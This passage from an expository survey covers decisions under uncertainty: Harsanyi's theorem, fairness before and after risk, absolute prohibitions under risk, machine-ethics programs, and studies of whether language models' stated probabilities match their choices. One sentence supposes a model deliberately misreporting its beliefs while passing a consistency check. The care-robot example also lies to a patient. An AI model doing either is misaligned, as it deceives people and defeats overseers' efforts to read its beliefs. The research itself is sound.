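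"Do what is best for John" also leaves open whose attitude to risk should count. Buchak argues that someone choosing on another person's behalf should use that person's attitude to risk. Luc Bovens thinks it can be reasonable to be more cautious for other people than they would be for themselves. If John would gamble on B at odds of 9 to 1, Buchak's view is a reason for Jill to let him take it, but on Bovens's view she could still reasonably prescribe A.

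### Harsanyi's theorem

When an action affects several people, the agent also has to combine their prospects. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that two assumptions go most of the way toward settling how. The first is that each person's preferences over lotteries, and the overall ranking of lotteries, satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The second is the ex ante Pareto principle, where "ex ante" means before the uncertainty resolves. In the form needed here, a lottery that has a higher expected utility for everyone is better overall, and lotteries with the same expected utility for everyone are equally good. As Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, set out the result, the overall utility of an outcome $x$ must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

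$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x).$$

The proof starts from the Pareto principle, which implies that the overall value of a lottery is a function $F$ of the list of people's expected utilities. A fair coin toss between two lotteries gives each person the average of her two expected utilities. By the axioms, the overall value of the coin toss is also the average of the two lotteries' overall values. So $F$ applied to the average of two lists always equals the average of $F$ applied to each, which is possible only if $F$ is a weighted sum plus a constant. If the agent also treats everyone impartially, the weights are equal and she should maximize the sum of people's expected utilities. The theorem covers choices that don't affect who exists.

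Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations*, calls utilitarianism's indifference to the distribution of utilities its "most disturbing feature". Amartya Sen instead questioned whether the theorem supports utilitarianism at all. Its utilities represent preferences over gambles and may not measure how well off people are. If each person's utility were the square root of her welfare, adding up utilities would give extra weight to people who are badly off. Dietrich and Jabarian side with Sen, since they think the expectation of a correct measure of value need not determine how good a gamble is.

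### Fairness before or after the event

Suppose an official can give Adam and Bill 4.5 units of welfare each, or toss a coin to decide who gets 9 and who gets 1. The toss gives each of them an expected 5 units, so it is better for both if expected welfare measures how good a prospect is for a person. The official's principle is to maximize the sum of the square roots of people's welfare, which favors the worse off. She can apply this principle to the welfare they end up with or to the welfare they can expect beforehand.

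| | Heads (Adam, Bill) | Tails (Adam, Bill) | Principle applied after the toss | Principle applied before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5, 4.5 | $2\sqrt{4.5} \approx 4.24$ | $2\sqrt{4.5} \approx 4.24$ |
| Coin toss | 9, 1 | 1, 9 | $\sqrt{9} + \sqrt{1} = 4$ | $2\sqrt{5} \approx 4.47$ |

The two versions agree whenever the official knows what will happen, so she can't use her principle for cases of certainty to choose between them. If she applies the principle beforehand, she chooses a gamble even though she considers both possible results worse than equal shares. If she applies it afterward, she rejects an option that is better in expectation for everyone, which violates the ex ante Pareto principle.

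Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2012) for applying the ethical principle to how people actually end up. In their main case, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. One medicine leaves both with a considerable visual impairment (a utility of 0.8). The other leaves one child with perfect sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65). Each child is equally likely to get either result, so the second medicine has an expected utility of 0.825 for each. Teresa thinks that if she knew which child would be worse off, she ought to choose the first medicine.

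Teresa might defend the gamble by telling each child that a guardian with the same information would have chosen it for him. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that a guardian's job is to protect a child's real interests, so a better-informed guardian is a better one. If both guardians were fully informed, one of them would object to the gamble. Teresa doesn't know which one, but she knows she would agree with that guardian. This leads to their principle of full information, under which an agent who would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state should rank them that way even when she doesn't know which state is actual.

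Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to Harsanyi's result supports considering people's chances before the outcome is known. Suppose only one of two people, Adam or Bill, can receive a benefit, and both have an equal claim to it. If giving it to Adam is as good as giving it to Bill, the independence axiom implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it directly to either of them. But the toss seems fairer than giving the benefit directly to Adam, because it gives Bill a chance.

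Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve show that their principle can accommodate this by including people's chances in the description of the outcome. "Bill goes without" and "Bill goes without but had an even chance" are then different outcomes. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave open whether equal chances matter in themselves or only as a guard against favoritism. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) also work on combining the two kinds of fairness in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*.

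In the choice between equal shares and a split of 9 and 1, let $f$ be the value of having used a fair toss. The toss is now worth $4 + f$, so it is better than equal shares if $f$ is above about 0.24. The official can't infer $f$ from her judgments about cases in which everyone's fate is known from the start, because nobody in those cases has a chance of any other outcome.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the Pareto principle is incomplete because someone's prospects can depend on how we describe him. Adam and Bill can each expect 5 from the toss, but "the person who loses the toss" is certain to get 1, and would have had 4.5 from equal shares. If the principle favours an option only when it is better for people under every such description, it doesn't favour the toss and no longer conflicts with the after-the-event view. This solution is neat, but it greatly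 weakens the principle, since most risky policies have losers whom we could describe in this way.

Disagreement about probabilities can make the conflict worse. Suppose Adam is 90% sure the coin will land heads and Bill is 90% sure it will land tails. They can have 4 each, or bet on the toss so that the winner gets 6 and the loser gets 0. Each expects 5.4 from the bet, but it is certain to produce a total of 6 instead of 8. McCarthy notes that the ex ante Pareto principle, applied with each person's own probabilities, can favor an option that is guaranteed to turn out worse. In this example, the bet turns out worse even if only the total matters.

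Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply their argument, more tentatively, to a US task force's 2009 decision not to recommend routine mammograms for women in their forties. The task force judged that the expected harms of screening slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. But screening would have helped some of those who would otherwise end up worst off. A doctor acting only as each woman's agent has reason to follow her expected interests, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think public officials should also care about how health ends up being distributed.

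But the principle of full information doesn't help Jill. She would rank B above A if John had variant 1 and A above B if he had variant 2, so no single ranking holds in every state. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge that their argument has no force when only one person's interests are at stake, and they don't challenge the use of expected utility in such cases. The miners' rescuers are in Jill's position, because the best option depends on a fact they don't know.

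### Prohibitions under risk

Some principles don't rank outcomes. Suppose Jill accepts an absolute rule against killing patients. If she knows what each drug does, she can always tell what the rule forbids. But after two results of 1, drug B has about a 1.2% chance of killing John, and the rule as stated doesn't cover chances.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to extend such a rule to risky acts. If it forbids any risk of a violation, it forbids nearly everything, since almost any act might kill someone. If it forbids only acts that are certain to violate it, it almost never applies. The third option is a threshold, such as forbidding any act with more than a 5% chance of killing an innocent person. There is no obvious reason to choose 5% over 4% or 6%, but the more serious problem is that the risks from separate acts, each below the threshold,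 can add up to more than it allows.

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrate this with two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. A sniper can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. Her principle permits killing deliberate attackers but never people who endanger others by accident. She thinks there is a 4% chance that the first skier is innocent and, independently, a 4% chance that the second is. With a threshold of 5%, she may shoot either one. But the probability that at least one is innocent is

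$$1 - 0.96^2 = 0.0784,$$

so she may not perform the combined act of shooting both.

If she treats the two shots as separate acts, the threshold permits both, but it would forbid her from killing both skiers with one bullet, because that single act has a 7.84% chance of killing an innocent person. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets makes the difference. The threshold also violates the principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which holds that if each of two acts is appropriate whether or not the agent does the other, doing both is appropriate.

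Jill would face this problem with ordinary patients. If she gives B to patients with two results of 1, the chance that she kills at least one is about 4.8% after four patients and 6% after five. Huemer describes a similar problem for courts. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. If each conviction has a 1% chance of being mistaken, a system that convicts a thousand people will almost certainly punish an innocent person, and its designers know this in advance.

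Philosophers have tried several repairs:

- **A threshold for each person.** Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch apply the limit to the risk of wronging each individual, so the sniper may shoot both skiers. But small risks to the same person can also add up. Huemer adds that the view favors exposing many people to risks just below the limit over exposing one person to a risk just above it. With a limit of 5%, an agent could expose a thousand people to a 4% risk, killing about forty, but could not expose one person to a 6% risk.
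- **A rule about intentions.** Someone might forbid only intentional harm to the innocent, on the ground that people know their own intentions. Huemer doubts that they can be certain of them. The sniper also intends to shoot the skiers, and what she doesn't know is whether they are innocent.
- **Absolute priority for the rule.** The agent could minimize the chance of a violation and consider other values only to break ties. This would have Jill choose the drug with the lowest risk of death, however tiny the difference. Chad Lee-Stronach avoids this by ignoring very small probabilities, which brings back the problem of deciding what counts as small.
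- **Bounded benefits.** Seth Lazar and Lee-Stronach, and separately D. Black, put a limit on the total utility of saving lives and make killing an innocent person worse than that limit. For example, if saving lives can be worth at most 100 and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000, no number of lives can justify a certain killing, but enough lives can justify a risk of up to 10%.

The last repair lets the agent use ordinary expected utility. Suppose saving ten people is worth 50 and saving twenty is worth 70. Shooting one skier is worth $50 - 0.04 \times 1{,}000 = 10$, while shooting both is worth $70 - 80 = -10$, whether she uses one bullet or two. The sniper should therefore shoot one skier and let the other go. This is consistent, but ten people die whom she would have saved if the other group had not been on the mountain.

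Some opponents of consequentialism reject expected utility altogether because it gives an outcome the same utility whatever else might have happened. If a driver recklessly endangers a pedestrian and nobody gets hurt, the result has to count the same as that of a safe drive, unless the description of the outcome mentions the risk. But the pedestrian may still have a complaint about being endangered.

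Sven Ove Hansson suggests asking whether a risk belongs to a fair social system that benefits the person exposed to the risk. Driving on residential streets might pass this test, since everyone benefits from being able to drive. A few people will still die so that many others can save a little time. Philosophers who judge rules by each person's prospects beforehand can accept this more easily than those who judge them by what happens to the people who die, so the dispute about Adam and Bill comes up again.

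### Systems that apply stated principles

Software that applies an ethical principle has to either settle these questions explicitly or assume they don't arise. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel) describes a program that checks actions against several principles. The program represents a situation with a causal model, a utility for each act and consequence, and a list of what the agent intends. The causal model has yes-or-no variables and deterministic mechanisms.

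In one example, a care robot tells an elderly man that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. This is a lie, but it makes him exercise and he becomes healthy. The program's utilitarian principle permits the lie because it has the highest total utility, but the principle of double effect forbids it because the man's false belief is a bad effect used as a means to a good one. In the model, the lie is certain to work. If it worked only 20% of the time, a designer could replace utilities with expected utilities, but would still have to decide whether a false belief that will probably achieve nothing counts as a means.

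HERA uses probabilities for uncertainty about what is morally valuable, not for uncertainty about the facts. Its "belief in permissibility" for an act is the total probability of the models in which the act is permissible. Lindner and colleagues leave uncertainty about causes to future work. Extending this measure to factual uncertainty would not be enough to guide Jill. After one result of 1, B is permissible with probability 0.9 under the utilitarian principle, while A scores 0 because it is never the best drug. A robot that chose the act with the highest score would choose B, which is the mistake Jackson's case was meant to expose.

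Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) model a situation closer to Jill's in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*. Their system treats the causal rules as fixed and known, so all uncertainty lies in the agent's beliefs. They test it on Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which soldiers demand that a prisoner, Pablo, reveal where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is with his family. In their version, Pablo first says that Ramon is in Madrid, and then that he is in the cemetery. He intends both statements as lies, but Ramon is actually in the cemetery, and the soldiers find him and kill him.

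An absolute rule against lying forbids both lies. Both are permissible under a rule that allows lying to would-be murderers, or one that allows lying whenever Pablo believes honesty would lead to something worse. The cemetery lie is impermissible if judged by its actual consequences, but given the consequences Pablo expects, his best plan is to say "Madrid" and escape while the soldiers are away.

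"Expected" here doesn't mean an average. The system gives Pablo a single complete description of the world and calculates what would follow if it were true, much like a doctor who treats the most probable variant as certain. This can hide a relevant risk. Icard and colleagues assign −4 to a killing and −3 to harming someone. Suppose Pablo can't escape, and the soldiers will harm him if he stays silent or if they catch him lying. Since he believes that Ramon isn't in the cemetery, naming it and staying silent both come out at −3. If he gave probability $q$ to Ramon being there, naming the cemetery would be worth

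$$-3(1-q) - 4q = -3 - q,$$

so even a slight doubt would be a reason to stay silent.

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) adapts a procedure of Hansson's as an alternative to expected utility. The agent imagines looking back on her choice from each possible outcome and looks for an action she could defend from all of them. Suppose she can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If she tosses the coin and loses, she can still say the chance was worth taking, whereas if she takes the apple, she has to admit she passed up a good chance of something much better.

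In their program, an objection to an action's outcome succeeds if a rival action has an outcome that is better by some moral principle, and the rival's prospects by that principle were no worse when the agent chose. For a utilitarian principle, "prospects" means expected utility, so the procedure is closer to maximizing expected utility than it seems. If there is a single utility scale and one action alone has the highest expected utility, no objection to that action succeeds. The worst outcome of any other action is open to a successful objection, because it is no better than that action's expected utility, while the best action's best outcome is at least as good as its own, higher expected utility. After one result of 1, Jill can defend giving A even though B would probably have cured John, because B's expected utility was only 80, lower than A's.

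The procedure can differ from expected utility when the agent uses several principles or several classes of utility. Kolker and colleagues describe a library system that could use other students' borrowing records to recommend a book to a student before a test. The recommendation would raise the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54, with a 5% chance that the other students find out. If passing is worth 1 and discovery −1, recommending the book is worth 0.49 and the program selects it. If discovery is worth −5, recommending is worth 0.29, less than the 0.3 for doing nothing, so the program does nothing. Adding a rule against misusing data can also change the choice. If discovery is left out, there is an objection to every outcome of recommending, but to doing nothing only if the student fails. No action is fully defensible, so the program does nothing because that is more likely to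 have a defensible outcome.

Adding a rule against killing, which looks like an absolute prohibition, would never change Jill's choice between A and B. When B has the higher expected utility, A's only outcome faces an objection, so A scores 0. B scores the probability that John survives, so the program selects B. When A has the higher expected utility, A is fully defensible and the program selects it. Classes of utility have the opposite problem, because the program gives a higher class priority however improbable its outcomes are.

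Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extend the procedure to sequences of decisions. They note that most approaches to machine ethics either treat actions as deterministic or maximize expected utility. In their test case, Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbor Carla. If he waits two hours for his next delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he steals it, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting has one of −8.4. This calculation gives a risk that Hal imposes on Carla the same weight as a risk he already faces, and someone has to decide whether that is right before the program can calculate anything. *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection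 problem* (2021) argues that designers face a further ethical choice in deciding how much factual uncertainty a machine may act on, and what they may give up to reduce it.

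## How people and language models choose

Suppose John comes from a population in which only one person in ten has variant 1. Two results of 1 then give odds of 9 to 1 that he has it, and at that probability of 0.9 Jill should prescribe A. A doctor who prescribes B may have made an error of inference, forgetting how rare variant 1 is, arriving at 0.988, and correctly picking the best drug for that probability. Or she might have made an error of choice, working out the 0.9 and then treating it as certainty. Both errors expose John to the same 10% risk of death, but the two doctors need different help. Experimenters can tell the errors apart if subjects know how the evidence arises and what each outcome is worth, and report their probabilities as well as their choices.

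### Base rates in medical problems

Many experiments test inference alone, with problems like this one. In a screening program, 1% of women have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women with breast cancer and 9.6% of women without it. How likely is a woman with a positive mammogram to have breast cancer? Bayes' rule gives 7.8%, but people tend to give a much higher answer. Some mistake the 80% for the answer, and some give too little weight to the 1%, an error known as base-rate neglect.

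The problem is easier when it is stated in counts, which psychologists call natural frequencies. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* uses a version from Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage in which 100 out of 10,000 women have cancer. Of those 100 women, 80 have a positive mammogram, as do 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer. So 80 of the 1,030 women with positive mammograms have cancer. The counts already include the base rate, so finding the answer takes only an addition and a division.

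People solve Bayesian reasoning problems much more often when given counts (natural frequencies) instead of probabilities, but most still fail. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 4% of participants solved the problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. In their own experiment, many participants translated the counts back into probabilities and then got stuck.

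In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) showed that the method also works for harder problems, with several tests, several possible diseases or tests with more than two results. In Jill's original problem, out of a thousand patients, half with each variant, two tests would both give result 1 for 405 of those with variant 1 and 5 of those with variant 2. After two such results, she should therefore be $405/410 = 98.8\%$ sure of variant 1.

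Medical training doesn't seem to protect against these errors. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems, all stated in percentages. Between 65% and 93% of answers were wrong, depending on the problem. They also mention an earlier study in which 79% of 160 gynecologists failed a breast cancer problem.

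Participants also rated their certainty from 0 to 4. Hefter and colleagues counted the rating as positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one, so an average below zero means that total certainty was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Students averaged −0.83 and physicians −0.55, a difference that was not significant. Among the physicians, 19 specialists and senior doctors averaged −0.15 and 11 residents averaged −1.24. Experience may help, although these groups were small and came from only two hospitals. The problems supplied all the numbers needed and didn't ask anyone to choose a treatment, so these were errors of inference.

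### How much people learn from evidence

Base-rate neglect makes people too confident in a test result, but psychologists in the 1960s had mostly found that people were not confident enough in what the data showed. In a typical experiment by Ward Edwards, one bag held 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another held the reverse. The experimenter picked a bag at random and drew twelve chips, replacing each one, and eight were red. The odds that it was the mostly red bag are then $(7/3)^4$, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 0.97. Most people put it between 0.7 and 0.8, and Edwards called them conservative. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* quotes Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's reply that man is "not a conservative Bayesian: he is not Bayesian at all".

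The two findings are easier to reconcile than this suggests. Economists often describe people's answers with the equation

$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = c\,\log(\text{likelihood ratio}) + d\,\log(\text{prior odds}),$$

where Bayes' rule sets both $c$ and $d$ to 1. Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review of such experiments concluded that people usually give too little weight to both the evidence and the prior. With an even prior, as in the experiment with the bags, a low $c$ makes them too cautious. When the disease is rare, a low $d$ can make them too confident. Benjamin also found that people fall further short as the evidence gets stronger. With weak evidence they sometimes infer too much.

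Either error could lead Jill to the wrong drug. Suppose she starts from an even prior but gives the evidence only half its weight ($c = 0.5$). Two results of 1 then take her to odds of 9 to 1 instead of 81 to 1, and she prescribes A when B is worth 7.6 more. With the one-in-ten prior, neglecting the base rate leads her to prescribe B when A is worth 10 more.

### Reaching for a target

People do much better when the task is a movement. In an experiment that Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert published in 2004, participants reached for a target without seeing their hand. Halfway through the reach, they glimpsed a cursor that represented the hand, sometimes clearly and sometimes as a blur. The computer shifted the cursor sideways from the hand's true position by an amount that varied from trial to trial, averaging 1 cm with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm.

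The shift is a hidden state, and the glimpse is noisy data about it. The best estimate combines the glimpse with the prior, as the correction for the optimizer's curse does. For example, if a blurry glimpse puts the shift at 2 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the best estimate is 1.5 cm. After about a thousand practice trials, participants corrected their movements roughly this way. The blurrier the glimpse, the more they relied on the average shift, though nobody had told them what it was.

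*Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy tested how people choose where to aim. Participants had to touch a screen quickly. They won money for landing in a green circle and lost money for landing in a red one that partly overlapped it. They could see both circles, so the uncertainty came from the mechanism, their own imprecise movements, rather than from a hidden state.

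In a one-dimensional version of the trade-off, a touch on a green strip 18 mm wide earns 1 point, a touch anywhere to its left loses 5, and a touch to its right earns nothing. If a person's touches scatter around her aim with a standard deviation of 4 mm, she should aim 1.6 mm to the right of the strip's center, for an expected 0.944 points, compared with 0.914 if she aims at the center.

Adults seem to make this adjustment well. *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood* compared where 15 adults aimed with the best place to aim given each person's precision, in four combinations of penalty and distance between the circles. A line fitted to the results had a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 0.01, where always aiming at the best place would give 1 and 0. But the best aim points accounted for only about half the variation in where people aimed, so individuals were less accurate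 than the average suggests. In *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, people also aimed away from the penalty circle, whichever side of the target it was on.

*Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* warns that such experiments are not very sensitive tests of whether people know how much their movements vary. A large error about the probabilities can lower the average score very little. In the strip example, someone who wrongly thought her standard deviation was 5 mm would aim 2.5 mm to the right of center and still average 0.936 points, less than 1% below the best possible.

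People also sometimes plan movements badly. Wu, Dal Martello and Maloney (2009), in *Sub-Optimal Allocation of Time in Sequential Movements*, had people touch two targets in order within a time limit, and found that they divided the time badly between the two movements. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, people planned quick out-and-back pen movements poorly when trying to earn points, and showing them how much their movements varied didn't help. *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off* found that most people would gamble over how much effort a movement took, even if the gamble meant more effort on average. This might reflect their utilities rather than a mistake, since the second unit of effort may bother people less than the first.

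Several differences between the tasks could explain why people look much better at reaching. They learn the odds from hundreds of attempts, with feedback after each one, whereas in a medical problem they get three percentages and one chance. Reaching also never requires them to state a probability. Part of the contrast comes from scoring, which is more forgiving in reaching. An aim point a millimeter off is nearly as good as the best one, while an answer of 20% to the mammogram problem is counted as wrong. A doctor who made a similar error might lose nothing if her estimate and the correct probability fell on the same side of her threshold for acting.

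### Models that decide whether to try a task

An experimenter can ask a language model for a probability and a decision thousands of times. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of programming contracts that paid \$1 for correct code and cost \$1 for incorrect code. The hidden state was whether the model could do the job. For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. There were 512 series of nine contracts, chosen so that the model could complete half of the contracts overall. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, and accepting only those the model could complete would earn an average of \$0.50 per contract offered.

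The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them were overconfident, even after several failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, and by the fifth contract its acceptance rate had fallen to about half, which raised its profits.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose roughly rationally given their stated probabilities, and did badly because those probabilities were too high. Their evidence has two parts. Within each level of past winnings, a single cutoff in stated probability predicts nearly all of a model's decisions. They then used the cutoffs to calculate a utility function for each model. At the cutoff $p$, a model with winnings $w$ is indifferent between accepting and declining:

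$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w).$$

Each model's utility came out as increasing in money, as a rational agent's should. But this was bound to happen. Rearranging the equation gives

$$u(w+1) - u(w) = \frac{1-p}{p}\,\big(u(w) - u(w-1)\big),$$

so if one extra dollar is worth something, every extra dollar is, wherever the cutoffs lie between 0 and 1. The steady cutoffs are the real evidence. They show that a model's stated confidence is closely related to what it does.

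### Why one choice reveals so little

Sonnet 3.5 began turning down many more contracts, although its stated confidence fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, but the model would have behaved the same way if its confidence had fallen much more than it reported.

The same problem arises with Jill. Someone who sees her prescribe A after one result of 1 might infer that she gives variant 1 a probability of 0.9 and death a utility of −100. She could equally be 99% sure of variant 1 and give death a utility of −1,000. All that her choice reveals is that

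$$\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{\text{harm of B if John has variant 2}}{\text{benefit of B if he has variant 1}}.$$

Observing more choices of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because each prior is consistent with those choices under some set of utilities. Suppose the observer knows how accurate the tests are, and sees Jill stay with A after one result of 1 and switch to B after two. If her prior was even, her ratio of harm to benefit is between 9 and 81. If she started with odds of 10 to 1 on variant 1, the same choices imply a ratio between 90 and 810.

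Bets could reveal Jill's probability separately, as in Savage's theorem, if the prizes are worth the same to her whichever variant John has. It is harder to know what a dollar or a point is worth to a language model, if anything. Researchers therefore usually ask the model for its probability, and then have to check that its answer is related to its decisions.

### Do stated probabilities guide decisions?

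Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a check that doesn't require knowing a model's utilities. They used four diagnosis tasks, on structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants, with 200 cases each and five repetitions. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. In one conversation, a model stated the probability that a patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

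If a stated probability is the belief behind a model's decisions, it should satisfy two conditions. First, it should reflect all the information the model has about the patient's condition. If a doctor gives variant 1 a probability of 0.9 for each of a hundred patients but prescribes B mainly to those who have variant 1, she evidently knows more than she has reported. Second, as the stated probability rises, decisions should shift toward those that are better if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, the decisions match those of some nearly rational agent who holds the stated beliefs. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs might still meet both conditions.

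All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, though often by a small margin. Adding a model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 5% on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama-4 Scout. On the second condition, nine combinations clearly passed and one, Llama on fever, clearly failed. The other six were consistent with decisions that never shifted the wrong way but sometimes didn't shift at all.

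The first condition assumes that the value of a diagnosis depends only on whether the patient is ill. But a model might assign a higher loss to a missed diagnosis in an older patient. If its stated probabilities also gave age too little weight, its decisions would contain information about who was ill that those probabilities lacked, even though it had reported its beliefs sincerely. So some assumption about utilities is still needed.

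### The costs implied by a diagnosis

With stated probabilities in hand, an experimenter can work backward to the utilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for the same models and diagnosis tasks. If the patient has the condition with probability $p$, the expected costs are

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Diagnose the condition | $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ |
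| Rule it out | $p\,c_{FN}$ |
| Defer | $c_D$ |

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false positive, $c_{FN}$ that of a false negative and $c_D$ that of deferring. Like drug A, deferring has the same value whatever the hidden state. If a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive and deferring is half as bad, the model should rule the condition out when $p$ is below 0.125, diagnose it when $p$ is above 0.5 and defer in between.

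Yamin and colleagues estimated the costs that best explained each model's decisions, allowing for some randomness. Only the ratios between costs matter, because doubling all the costs and the amount of randomness would not change any choice probability. They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table gives the percentage of each model's decisions that were optimal given its stated probabilities and each set of costs. For the last column, they put the model's earlier probability into the prompt and estimated the costs again.

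| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models described their own priorities poorly, exaggerating how much worse they treated a false negative than a false positive. The comparison does favor the fitted costs, since the researchers chose them to match these decisions. Some of the agreement is also weak evidence, because a few models deferred almost every time on some tasks, and any very low cost of deferring would explain that.

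Reminding a model of its own probability gives it no new information about the patient, yet it made the decisions more consistent and changed the penalties they implied. The models deferred less, as if the penalty for deferring had risen. Supplying the true probability had a similar effect, so an attempt to correct the inference also changed the choice rule. Yamin and colleagues had predicted how much each model would gain from better probabilities if its penalties stayed the same. The actual gains were, if anything, slightly lower where the predicted gains were larger (a correlation of −0.26).

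Telling the models which costs to use usually moved their implied costs toward the requested ones, but the shift was often too small or too large. The implied costs moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

### One choice in three wordings

An agent who maximizes expected utility should make the same choice however someone words the problem. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with three instructions. Suppose a model is deciding whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease, which the patient has with probability $p$:

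- **Threshold.** Screen if the probability of disease is at least 10%.
- **Error costs.** Missing a case is nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient. Screening is better when $9p > 1-p$.
- **Bet.** Accept a bet that gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. Its expected gain is positive when $9p - (1-p) > 0$.

All three come to $p > 0.1$. Smolin and Wilder also used ratios of 2, 4 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3%, 20% and 5%. They asked 16 questions about each of 500 patients, 500 games of Werewolf (in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf) and 500 pairs of conditions from social science experiments, where the model had to predict which condition would produce the higher average response. The nine models were GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and three sizes of Gemma 3.

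For each case, Smolin and Wilder inferred the single number that best explained a model's answers and treated it as the model's degree of belief. They then used some of the answers to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80–95% of the time. In the best models, one directly stated probability was enough to achieve over 90% of this predictive success, so asking a strong model how likely something is is a good way to measure its belief.

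Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder don't call it irrational, since a risk-averse agent might value points in a way that makes the bet less attractive. Of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra's were closest to the instructed thresholds, followed by Qwen3 32B's and then Gemma 3 4B's.

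This result is better than what the earlier diagnosis study found when it told models which costs to use. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but the task was also easier, with two options instead of three. The test measures consistency, so a model could pass it with inaccurate probabilities. For example, a model that always acted as if a patient had a 30% chance of disease would pass even if the true chance were 5%.

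Even a consistent model may not have one fixed belief about a case. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each domain, then asked for a probability five times after each one. About half the variation in a model's answers on the same case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Two runs of the same model on the same patient can therefore end in different decisions, even though each decision follows from the probability given in that run.
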